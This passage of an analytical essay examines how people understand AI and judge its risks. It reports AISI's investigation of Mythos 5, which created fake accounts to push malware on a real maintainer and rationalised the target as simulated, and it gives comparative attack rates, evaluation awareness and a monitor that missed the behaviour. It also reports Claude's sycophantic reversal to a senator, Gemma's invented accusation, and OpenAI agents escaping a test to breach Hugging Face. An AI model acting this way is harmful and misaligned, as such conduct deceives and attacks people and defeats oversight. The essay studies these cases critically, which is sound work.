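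They also point out that all the invalid arguments supported the maintainer being simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and a model that concluded so had less need of an invalid argument. A fairer test would include some simulated maintainers and check whether the model's errors still favoured continuing the attack.

Motivated reasoning of this kind differs from using fake accounts to deceive the maintainer. The claim that the maintainer was simulated was false, but the investigation doesn't establish that Mythos 5 made it to mislead anyone reading its reasoning. It could have been more like an excuse that a person half believes.

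The reruns also show that a model's own account may reveal little about its conduct. An interviewer who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would often have heard that it was wrong, and might have concluded that the model would not carry it out. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depended on the question, and the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

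Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' answers and reasoning text, and that it is unclear how to verify either. Their evidence about what the models did in the reruns is stronger than their evidence about why. They suggest that training may have taught Mythos 5 to judge such an attack correctly when someone asks about it but not to apply that judgment during a long, difficult task. They could not test this without detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

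### Differences between models

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was isolated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. Not all of these attempted attacks involved deceiving a person, but the results suggest that any general theory of what "AI" will do to people will be wrong about some models.

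The low rates do not prove that the newer Anthropic models are more trustworthy. Those models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including respecting its limits. Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have acted differently on the real internet.

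### What the maintainer could see

The maintainer had far less information than the investigators. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's messages to the maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair". An offended programmer could have written the same words. The maintainer could see the code and the messages, but not the agent's reasoning text or the task it was trying to complete.

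The maintainer kept the project safe by refusing the code, and didn't need a theory of who had sent it or why. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. Zhan and colleagues' interviewees were similarly practical, checking answers depending on the stakes. This habit protects people from false statements, whether they result from error or deception.

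AISI needed much more evidence to call the conduct deceptive. It had the public traces on GitHub, the full transcripts and the unsummarised reasoning, and it could rerun the attack with different information. It has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

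A reader who can see a model's reasoning may still fail to recognise deception. In another incident at Anthropic, Mythos 5 also wrongly treated its targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the company's automated monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it. A person who read in a reasoning panel that the target was only part of an exercise could also accept that justification.

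When ChatGPT gives a user an invented reference, the user usually has only the conversation as evidence. They can look up the paper to confirm that the reference is false, and ask again in a new chat to see whether the mistake recurs. To show that ChatGPT deceived them, they would need evidence that it invented the reference to serve a goal, and neither the reference nor the chatbot's explanation of it can provide that.

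## Surveys and experiments on public judgments of AI risk

A user who wrongly concludes that ChatGPT lied about a reference may stop asking it for references. The mistake has wider consequences if it changes how dangerous the person thinks AI is or which laws they support. Finding a worried person with a false belief about AI doesn't show that the folk theory shaped their views.

### A test for distortion

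A belief distorts someone's judgment of a risk if the belief is false, if changing it would change the judgment, and if the judgment is further from the evidence with the belief than without it. Let $J_b$ be a person's estimate of a risk while they hold the false belief, $J_c$ their estimate after someone corrects it, and $E$ the estimate that the evidence supports. The belief distorts the estimate when

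$$|J_b - E| > |J_c - E|.$$

Studies need to compare people's estimates with the evidence because a false belief can lead to a good estimate. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. Suppose someone guesses 50% because they falsely believe that AI systems resent humans, then lowers the guess to 10% after being corrected. The false belief had brought the guess closer to the result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which made such attempts in 7% of samples, the same belief would have distorted the first guess, and the correction would have brought it closer to the result.

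Few risks have a measured rate. Experts disagree about AI's long-term effect on society and about whether it could cause human extinction, so there is no agreed value of $E$. A study can show that a belief changes people's judgments of these risks, but a separate argument is needed to show that it makes those judgments worse.

### An assistant called Corion

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested whether beliefs about an AI's nature change how threatening AI seems. They ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information.

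The first experiment varied autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. In one version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the other, it stayed off until someone turned it on. The second experiment varied sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Corion either felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze or felt nothing. The third and fourth experiments combined these descriptions to make Corion autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

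Participants rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about AI in general. Three questions measured perceived harm (for example, whether AI may harm future generations), and three measured support for bans on advanced AI.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). The figures for experiments 3 and 4 are converted from the published $F$ statistics using $d \approx 2\sqrt{F/\mathit{df}}$, where $\mathit{df}$ is the error degrees of freedom.

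| Effect | Experiment 1 (254 people) | Experiment 2 (256) | Experiment 3 (741) | Experiment 4 (1,451) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy on mind attribution | 1.47 | Not tested | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Sentience on mind attribution | Not tested | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Autonomy on perceived harm | 0.28 | Not tested | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Sentience on perceived harm | Not tested | 0.32 | None detected | None detected |
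| Autonomy on support for bans | None detected | Not tested | None detected | None detected |
| Sentience on support for bans | Not tested | 0.30 | −0.15 | None detected |

Sentience did far more than autonomy to make Corion seem to have a mind. Autonomy raised perceived harm more consistently than sentience did, but the effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in the third experiment and 0.3% in the fourth, where it was barely significant ($p = 0.043$). Pauketat and colleagues pooled 42 effects and found a larger average effect for sentience (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70). These averages combine mind attribution with perceived harm and other outcomes, so they don't show that sentience raises perceived harm more than autonomy does.

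The experiments greatly changed what people believed about Corion but only slightly changed how harmful they thought AI is. In the first experiment, the description raised Corion's perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 on a 100-point scale but raised perceived harm by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. One likely reason is that the harm questions were about all AI, and people may sensibly have thought that one fictional assistant told them little about the rest. A belief about AI in general could have a larger effect.

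Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and had no detectable effect in the last. Autonomy never changed support significantly, although people who saw more harm in AI tended to support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. These results don't rule out a causal link between perceived harm and support for bans, because autonomy changed perceived harm so little. If autonomy raises perceived harm by 0.11 standard deviations and the correlation of 0.58 is entirely causal, support for bans should rise by only about 0.06 standard deviations, too little for even the largest experiment to detect reliably. That experiment does make an effect on support much above 0.1 unlikely.

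The questions about bans also fit the story poorly. One was about AI-enhanced humans, who have little to do with an assistant that switches itself on. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research, a policy much more closely related to what participants had read about.

### Inferring one capacity from another

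When participants read only about Corion's sentience or only about its autonomy, they inferred the other. In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this may explain why sentience raised perceived harm in that experiment but not in the later ones, which stated whether Corion was autonomous and so left less to infer. An exploratory analysis supports this explanation. They also note that the third experiment took place after ChatGPT's release, when news coverage of AI had changed.

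Users of an interface have to infer what an AI is, whereas a vignette tells them. Users of a chatbot that writes about its feelings are in a similar position to the second experiment's participants, who had signs of one capacity and inferred the other. Such a chatbot could make AI seem to act for itself, and therefore seem slightly more threatening. But chatbot users also have evidence that people who read about Corion lacked, for instance that the chatbot usually does nothing until someone types a message. Nobody has yet run the Corion experiment with a real interface.

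The experiments also can't show distortion, because whatever participants read about Corion was true of Corion. If anything, the effect of autonomy looks reasonable, because a system that chooses its own goals and acts without instructions can do harm that a calculator can't, and AISI's test provided real examples. Generalizing from one assistant to all AI is doubtful, since the models in AISI's scenarios behaved very differently from one another.

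### Metaphors and trust

The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected allow a different comparison, because participants also answered questions about how far they trusted AI and whether they would use it. The researchers scored how human-like each metaphor was by having a language model estimate which pronoun would fit in place of "AI":

$$A = \log\frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}.$$

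"AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". The method measures language rather than belief, and someone may call AI a teacher because it explains things well, without thinking it has a mind. So the rise in human-like metaphors doesn't mean an equal rise in the number of people who believe machines have minds.

Over the same period, the metaphors became 41% warmer and implied 8% less competence. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers.

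Demographics and AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% in willingness to use AI. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%. Scores for warmth and competence predicted trust about as well as AI use did, while scores for human-likeness predicted it less well. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less.

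Human-like metaphors were associated with higher trust in some groups but not others. Women and non-binary people used more of them than men but trusted AI less, while older participants used more of them than younger ones and trusted AI more. The kind of person people compare AI to, such as a friend or a thief, may matter more for trust than whether they compare it to a person at all.

The study can't show that metaphors distort judgments of risk. It measured trust and willingness to use AI, and someone can trust a chatbot with a recipe while fearing what AI will do to elections. Some metaphors also contain the judgment they are supposed to predict. One participant compared AI to "a tame wolf" because it could be dangerous, and someone who calls AI a thief has already expressed distrust. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect, and that giving a metaphor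 first may have influenced participants' later answers.

In experiments on crime, a metaphor changed people's views. People who thought of crime as a virus infecting a city were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than people who thought of it as a beast. Researchers could run a similar experiment by describing AI to participants as either a genie or a tool and then asking them about regulation.

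### A financial adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, measured perceived risk, but only the risk of following one chatbot's advice. They had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a human photo or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or a bot number, and wrote in a friendly or machine-like style.

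The friendly style raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photo raised them by 0.20, while the name made almost no difference. None of the eight combinations significantly changed how much people trusted the adviser.

Participants' impressions varied much more than the designs did, and these impressions were associated with trust. Participants who found the adviser more human-like had more confidence in its competence, and those with more confidence saw less risk in its advice. Reani and colleagues therefore conclude that human-likeness indirectly reduces perceived risk. But their results also include a larger direct association in the opposite direction, so overall, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with 0.08 points more perceived risk.

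Whether a human-like adviser seemed riskier depended on how much people said they knew about finance. Among those who said they knew little, the association between human-likeness and perceived risk was −0.09 indirectly, through confidence, and 0.04 directly, so a human-like adviser seemed slightly less risky overall. Among those who said they knew a lot, the figures were −0.06 and 0.16, so it seemed slightly riskier.

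This experiment is only weak evidence that a persona makes inexperienced investors less careful, which would be a serious problem. The associations with trust and risk are correlations between participants' ratings, and may only reflect that some people give higher ratings than others. Participants who found the adviser human-like were reporting an impression, not a false belief. The risk ratings had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the inexperienced participants underestimated the risk or the experienced ones overestimated it.

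### Public fears in 2021 and 2023

Public concern about AI was already high before most people had used a chatbot. The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey began in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Pauketat and colleagues report that 69% of US adults then thought AI might harm people in the country, and 65% thought it might harm future generations. Few of them could have gotten these fears from using a chatbot's interface.

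*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compared that survey with two more from 2023, for a total of 3,500 respondents. Mind attribution and perceived threat both rose over the period. In 2023, one in five US adults believed some AI was already sentient, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI.

If these figures describe the same public, at least 43% of adults supported banning smarter-than-human AI without believing that any existing AI was sentient. The belief that AI is already sentient therefore can't explain most of that support, but beliefs about future AI might, since the median respondent expected sentient AI within five years. People may also have wanted to ban sentient AI to keep it from suffering.

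Mind attribution and perceived threat both rose between the surveys, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. During that period, Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot was sentient, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and prominent researchers called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Any of these events could have changed both beliefs. The surveys also predate reasoning panels, so they are mainly useful as a baseline.

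### Chatbot use and concern in 2026

Public concern about AI remained widespread in 2026. In February, Pew Research Center found that 40% of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive effect, and 31% expected equal amounts of both. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

If the things people see in chatbots made them more fearful, we might expect more concern in groups that use chatbots more. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) seems to fit this, because adults under 30 were both the most likely to use chatbots and the most negative about AI. But Pew Research Center's figures for income and ethnicity show the opposite pattern:

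| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 66% | 48% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% |
| White adults | 46% | 43% |
| Asian adults (English speakers) | 70% | 24% |

People of different ages, incomes and ethnicities differ in many ways besides chatbot use, so comparing these groups can't isolate the effect of use. Part of the age gap also arises because 21% of the oldest group were unsure, compared with 8% of the youngest. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap between these two groups falls from 13 points to about 8.

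Polls from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compare users with non-users directly. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it at most a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day. The June–July poll of 1,320 US adults found:

| View of AI | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the US over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
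| Positive for the US over ten years | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for education | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Negative for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate it | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users were much less negative overall, but they were just as worried about jobs and privacy as non-users, and most of them wanted more regulation. The size of the overall gap is uncertain. In the February–March poll, 46% of non-users and 34% of heavy users expected a negative effect on the country, a gap of 12 points, compared with 25 in the other poll. Most respondents took part in both polls, but they could move between groups because the question about use covered only the past month.

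Using AI may make people more optimistic about it, but worried people may also avoid it. When Pew asked non-users why they did not use chatbots, 54% gave concern about their personal information as a major reason and 45% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy. Lack of interest was more common, at 60%.

In the Annenberg poll, the people who see AI interfaces most are the least negative about AI, which is some evidence against the idea that interfaces frighten people. But the results would look the same if friendly, useful chatbots made their users too optimistic, so interfaces could still be distorting judgments of risk.

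### Jobs, privacy and distrust of companies

People have many reasons to worry about AI that don't depend on a theory of how it works. The Annenberg polls asked about 13 areas of life, and respondents were most negative about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. In June and July, 51% expected AI to make online news and information less accurate. Medical research was the only area where more respondents expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). People with a single picture of AI as a hostile mind would probably not have given such varied answers.

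Someone can worry about AI taking jobs whether they believe it is autocomplete, a database or a person, because the worry requires only that AI can do work employers now pay people for. Privacy is a partial exception, since a person's estimate of the risk may depend on whether they think a chatbot forgets each conversation, stores it or learns from it. But much of the worry about privacy could come from experience with other technology companies. Pew Research Center found that 71% of respondents expected AI to make their personal information less secure, a far larger share than used chatbots.

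Distrust of institutions is another likely cause. In the Pew survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in government regulation rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president in that period explains these shifts far better than any new belief about how AI works.

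The share of people who opposed new data centers in their area also changed quickly, rising from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg polls, while the share who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same. Non-users and heavy users opposed them at similar rates (64% and 60%). People can object to a data center's noise or electricity use regardless of what they think a language model is.

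The effect of news coverage is harder to assess, because survey answers about how much people have heard about AI can include conversations at work. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. But people who had heard a lot were about as likely as those who had heard a little to expect AI to have a negative effect on society (39% and 41%), and more likely to expect a positive one (20% and 13%).

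The other causes could explain most of the concern. But neither poll asked people how chatbots work or whether chatbots have minds, so the polls can't rule out that folk theories also contribute.

### Errors in both directions

A folk theory could make people worry too little about one risk and too much about another:

| Theory | Risk it could hide | Risk it could exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot looks up stored answers | An agent takes harmful steps that nobody requested | Another user retrieves a private conversation word for word |
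| A chatbot has a human-like mind | A system does harm without any ill will | A system harms people out of spite or revenge |

People who believe the lookup theory would expect trouble from the database, such as wrong entries or leaks. They would have less reason to expect an agent with access to their email or code to do something they had not asked for. A store of answers would not create fake identities to pressure a programmer, as Mythos 5 did. People who believe AI can only do what humans tell it to do would be just as unprepared for such behavior.

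This danger is plausible but untested, because none of these studies asked about both the lookup theory and the risks of agents. People may also see chatbots and agents as different machines and have a separate theory for each. But most people probably don't have agents in mind when they judge AI. When Pew Research Center asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, fewer than 0.5% of adults named agents.

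People who think of AI as human-like might expect it to feel resentment or greed or to want power, since those are familiar reasons for humans to do harm. The videos that presented language models as companions made people more willing to attribute intentions and feelings to them, but the researchers did not ask about danger. In the Corion experiments, feelings alone did little to make AI seem harmful once participants knew whether Corion was autonomous. Thinking of AI as human-like could still make people fear malice too much, but these experiments provide little evidence that it does.

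The same theory could also make people too trusting. We expect someone who calls an act wrong to be reluctant to do it. In AISI's reruns, Mythos 5 usually answered that its attack would harm a real person, and then continued the attack. That answer would have reassured someone who judged the model as they would a colleague.

To test whether a false belief about AI internals distorts judgments of risk, researchers could ask people to predict how often particular models exceeded their instructions in tests with known results. They would then correct the belief for a randomly chosen half and ask everyone to predict again. If the belief was distorting judgments, the corrected group's errors should shrink. The experiment should include both well-behaved and badly behaved models, because a correction that only made people more fearful would improve predictions about the badly behaved models and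 worsen predictions about the others.

The correction could also lead people to stop exaggerating one risk but overlook another, if they learn that a chatbot has no feelings and conclude that it can't pursue a goal.

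## Case reports and surveys on policymakers

A mistaken theory of chatbots can affect many more people when a legislator or judge holds it. Public records rarely show what officials believe about how a chatbot works, but they show how officials use what it writes. An official can offer a chatbot's answer as testimony, to support what the answer states, or as a record of conduct, to show only that the system produced those words. Courts make a similar distinction with human statements. A letter stating that a bridge is safe is good evidence that somebody made the claim, even if it is poor evidence about the bridge.

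### The Sanders interview

On 19 March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, published a nine-minute video of himself questioning Claude about AI and privacy. *AI, Democracy And The Politics Of The Kitchen Table* (Carvão, 2026) describes Sanders at one end of a long conference table, facing a smartphone on a microphone stand where a guest's face would normally be. The room is dark and the music slightly sinister, according to *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back* (Aiello, 2026), and Claude speaks in what sounds like a young woman's voice. The caption describes what "an AI agent says about the dangers of AI" as shocking.

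Sanders first asks how much of the information AI collects is used, and what about this would surprise Americans. Claude answers that companies track people's browsing, location and purchases, and even how long they pause on a web page, then use AI to build detailed profiles. When he asks about the goal, it replies, "Money, Senator, it's fundamentally about profit." IBTimes UK reports that Claude also describes political campaigns that look for voters with vulnerabilities such as financial anxiety or social isolation, and send them messages the wider public never sees.

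Sanders then asks about a moratorium on new AI data centers. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* quotes this exchange most fully. Claude calls the question tough and says that a moratorium would buy time, but that strict rules on collecting and using data might be the stronger approach. Sanders objects that AI companies are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to prevent such rules, and asks whether, "given that reality", a moratorium makes sense. Claude answers, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality", and endorses the moratorium as pragmatic.

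### Why Claude changed its answer

Techdirt calls the reversal sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. But a human adviser might also have changed their answer, because Sanders had given a reason with some basis. IBTimes UK reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced $100 million for a political action committee that opposes strict AI regulation, and that Meta had set aside tens of millions for another. Sanders had also changed the question. Claude first compared a moratorium with targeted rules, then considered a moratorium assuming the rules could not pass. Someone could consistently prefer the rules and accept a moratorium as second best.

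Claude's omission of an objection is better evidence of sycophancy. Claude told Sanders that a moratorium would give lawmakers "actual leverage", assuming that it would pass. A good adviser would have pointed out that companies that can block rules on data collection can presumably block a moratorium too, and would have more reason to. Fortune (2026) reported six days later that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea.

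Claude's agreement supports the moratorium only if Claude would have been less likely to agree with a bad proposal. Let $M$ be the claim that a moratorium is a good idea, and $A$ the event that Claude endorses it after Sanders objects. Then

$$\frac{P(M\mid A)}{P(\text{not }M\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid M)}{P(A\mid \text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}.$$

If Claude gives in to most of a senator's objections, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and Claude's agreement should hardly change anyone's mind.

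Two informal tests suggest that Claude's answers depended on who was asking. Gizmodo describes a comparison by Will Manidis, who founded an AI company. Claude described data collection as huge in scale when the questioner was supposedly Sanders, and as mostly harmless when it was supposedly the president. In its own interview, Techdirt told Claude that it was writing a critical article, and Claude criticised the video. Neither test is rigorous, since random sampling alone can change an answer and a proper comparison would repeat each version many times. Techdirt fairly calls its own interview and the senator's "equally meaningless" as evidence about policy. But its warning not to treat chatbot output as evidence of anything goes too far, since it had just used Claude's output as evidence of sycophancy.

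The spoken interface probably made the reversal more persuasive. A person who admits to having been naive has reconsidered an earlier view, but Claude's admission doesn't show that Claude reconsidered anything.

### Critics and defenders

The critics came from more than one side of politics. RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026), on a conservative site, complains that Sanders treated generated answers almost like sworn testimony. It accepts that data collection raises real concerns, but argues that Claude putting them in complete sentences doesn't make them any truer. Aiello quotes a Reddit user who called confirming a decision you have already made "the worst way to use this technology".

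The security expert Bruce Schneier was more favourable. In *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026), he wrote only that "Claude is actually pretty good on the issues." Gizmodo thought the presentation overdone but credited Sanders with drawing attention to something many people already know. Much of what Claude told Sanders has better support elsewhere. Aiello points to reporting on Instacart's pricing experiments and to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which apps took data on some 87 million Facebook users without their permission.

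Both sides can be right, because the critics are judging whether Claude's statement is a good reason to believe the claims, while the defenders are judging whether the claims are true. Anyone who wants to rely on the claims about pricing or elections can cite the reporting instead of Claude.

Techdirt objects that Claude's description fits data brokers and advertising firms, while Anthropic sells subscriptions and access to its models. This is the most useful criticism of the interview because sound claims can still mislead if they are about the wrong companies, and it would apply even if Claude had never changed its answer. Techdirt also acknowledges that AI companies are building detailed profiles from people's conversations, a separate privacy problem that may need its own law.

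Some of the commentary relied on folk theories too. The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI* said that language models "can only scrape the internet for ideas that already exist", which is close to the lookup theory. A Reddit user thought that companies program chatbots to agree "so you keep paying for the plan", but the agreement, like flattery, may be an unintended side effect. Gizmodo imagined Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, having to tell Congress either that Claude gives bad information or that it has been more forthcoming than he has. This assumes that Claude has inside knowledge of the company, but Claude could be entirely right about data collection just because its training data included news reports.

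### A proposal older than the interview

The interview can't have led Sanders to support a moratorium. Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* that he had endorsed one on 16 December 2025, three months before the interview, citing AI's effects on employment and children's development. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a February 2026 statement from his office, he also cited land and water use, electricity costs and the fear that AI could escape human control.

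Six days after the video, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. Their press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cites a 2023 call for a pause by more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, along with remarks by the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but does not mention Claude. The people it cites have experience building AI, though two of the remarks were conditional on other countries or companies slowing down too.

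Sanders held his position before he asked Claude, so a mistaken view of Claude is unlikely to have distorted it, and telling him that Claude's agreement meant little would probably not have changed it. He also rejected Claude's first answer, which he would have had more reason to accept if he had regarded Claude as an expert witness.

The video may have had more effect on its viewers. It had about 2.6 million views when Aiello wrote about it, but a view count doesn't show whether anyone became more worried or supported the bill. It is also unclear whether Sanders thought Claude had special insight into the industry or used it to get people to listen to an old argument. Peters would call the second attitude strategic pretence, and the two would look the same on screen.

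### A judge who questioned Copilot

In October 2024, New York judge Jonathan Schopf used output from Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, both as testimony and as a record of conduct. According to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, an expert witness had cross-checked a calculation of lost value with Copilot, and Schopf then questioned the chatbot himself.

*Garbage In, Garbage Out*, an account of the ruling by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, describes the judge's test. He asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund in December 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. It gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers are within about 0.3% of one another, but unless they rest on different assumptions about fees or dividends, at least two of them are wrong. The court had "no objective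 understanding as to how Copilot works", but it didn't need one to see that the answers differed.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. eDiscovery Today (2024) quotes the replies, in which Copilot advised checking critical matters and noted that courts have strict standards. The advice was sensible but adds almost nothing to the test, because a chatbot trained to be cautious would probably give it whether its calculations were right or wrong.

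In a footnote, the judge recalled the saying "garbage in, garbage out" and concluded that users must know which inputs give the most accurate results. But he had entered the same question three times, so poor inputs can't explain why the answers differed. Sampling is a more likely explanation.

### Officials who inferred bias

Other officials have cited a chatbot's words as evidence of what its maker, or the model itself, is trying to do. In October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models that developers can download. When someone asked whether she had ever been accused of rape, Gemma invented an accusation from a 1987 election campaign, though her campaign was in 1998, and supplied fake links to news articles. Blackburn (2025) also alleged a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" and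 told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

Gemma's output is strong evidence that it made a false and damaging statement, but much weaker evidence of bias, because showing bias requires comparing answers about different people. Castro (2025) reports such a comparison in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Only the smallest model of the newest Gemma generation made the accusation, and it gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators. Castro doesn't say how many senators or repetitions the comparison covered. The comparison undermines the inference of bias from this one example, but it can't show that Google's models treat conservatives fairly in general. In her letter, Blackburn sensibly asked Google, rather than Gemma, to explain how the error arose.

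A few months earlier, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had written to four companies about how their chatbots had answered a request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. His office called this a "straightforward historical question", objected that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Donald Trump last, and suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes Bailey's complaint in the letters about claims that chatbots "simply ferret out facts from the vast worldwide web".

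That phrase describes the lookup theory. Anyone who expects a chatbot to fetch facts will naturally suspect tampering when it returns an opinion they find absurd. But a ranking of presidents is a judgment that can't be looked up in a database, and a model can produce one without anyone choosing the order. The letters don't establish that Bailey believed the lookup theory, since he may only have been holding the companies to their advertising. His complaint would be strongest if a company had advertised neutral facts, and the advertisement would then be better evidence than the ranking.

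In March 2026, Emil Michael, a senior US defense official, defended the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He relied on Anthropic's constitution, a document of principles for Claude, rather than on anything Claude had written in a chat. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes him saying that the company's policy preferences were "baked into the model through its constitution, its soul". The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports his warning that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armor as a result.

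Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked why anyone would say that Claude has a soul. Michael was right that training a model on a document about values can affect its conduct, even if the word "soul" is easy to mock. But he inferred a risk of faulty body armor from that document, and testing Claude on the relevant military tasks would provide far better evidence of that danger than reading its principles.

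The accounts of these American cases mention answers or training documents, but no reasoning panel. French prosecutors, by contrast, treated the cause of a chatbot's output as something to investigate. According to The Gleaner (2025), they added Holocaust-denying posts by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to an existing investigation of the platform and said that "the functioning of the AI will be examined". Denying the Holocaust can be a crime in France, so the posts matter whatever caused them.

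### Lawsuits in Florida and California

State lawsuits also use chatbot output as a record of conduct. A complaint against OpenAI by the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) quotes statements that ChatGPT made to users, including that school shootings are "a perfect tool for the deep state". The quotations, which come from a review of 47,000 conversations, show that ChatGPT can produce such claims, but a few striking examples don't show how often it does.

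The Florida complaint describes chatbot memory more accurately than many users do. It distinguishes between OpenAI training its models on conversations and ChatGPT saving details for later chats, which people interviewed about memory often conflated. It also calls ChatGPT a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect data. Taken literally, that gives the chatbot a motive, but the legal claim doesn't depend on this reading because Florida is accusing OpenAI of misleading its customers.

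California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 relies much less on what a chatbot said. It concerns an attack in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the filing, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part and the intrusion lasted two and a half days. Both companies' accounts support the main event. Hugging Face found that someone had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems.

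Attorney General Rob Bonta could also demand information, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. A company's admission against its own interest is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's agreement with a senator. The gap between the two figures is harder to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control, because many of the undisclosed incidents could have been minor.

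The claims in California's complaint against OpenAI are still allegations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages, so even a formal investigation may get only part of the record. OpenAI told reporters that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

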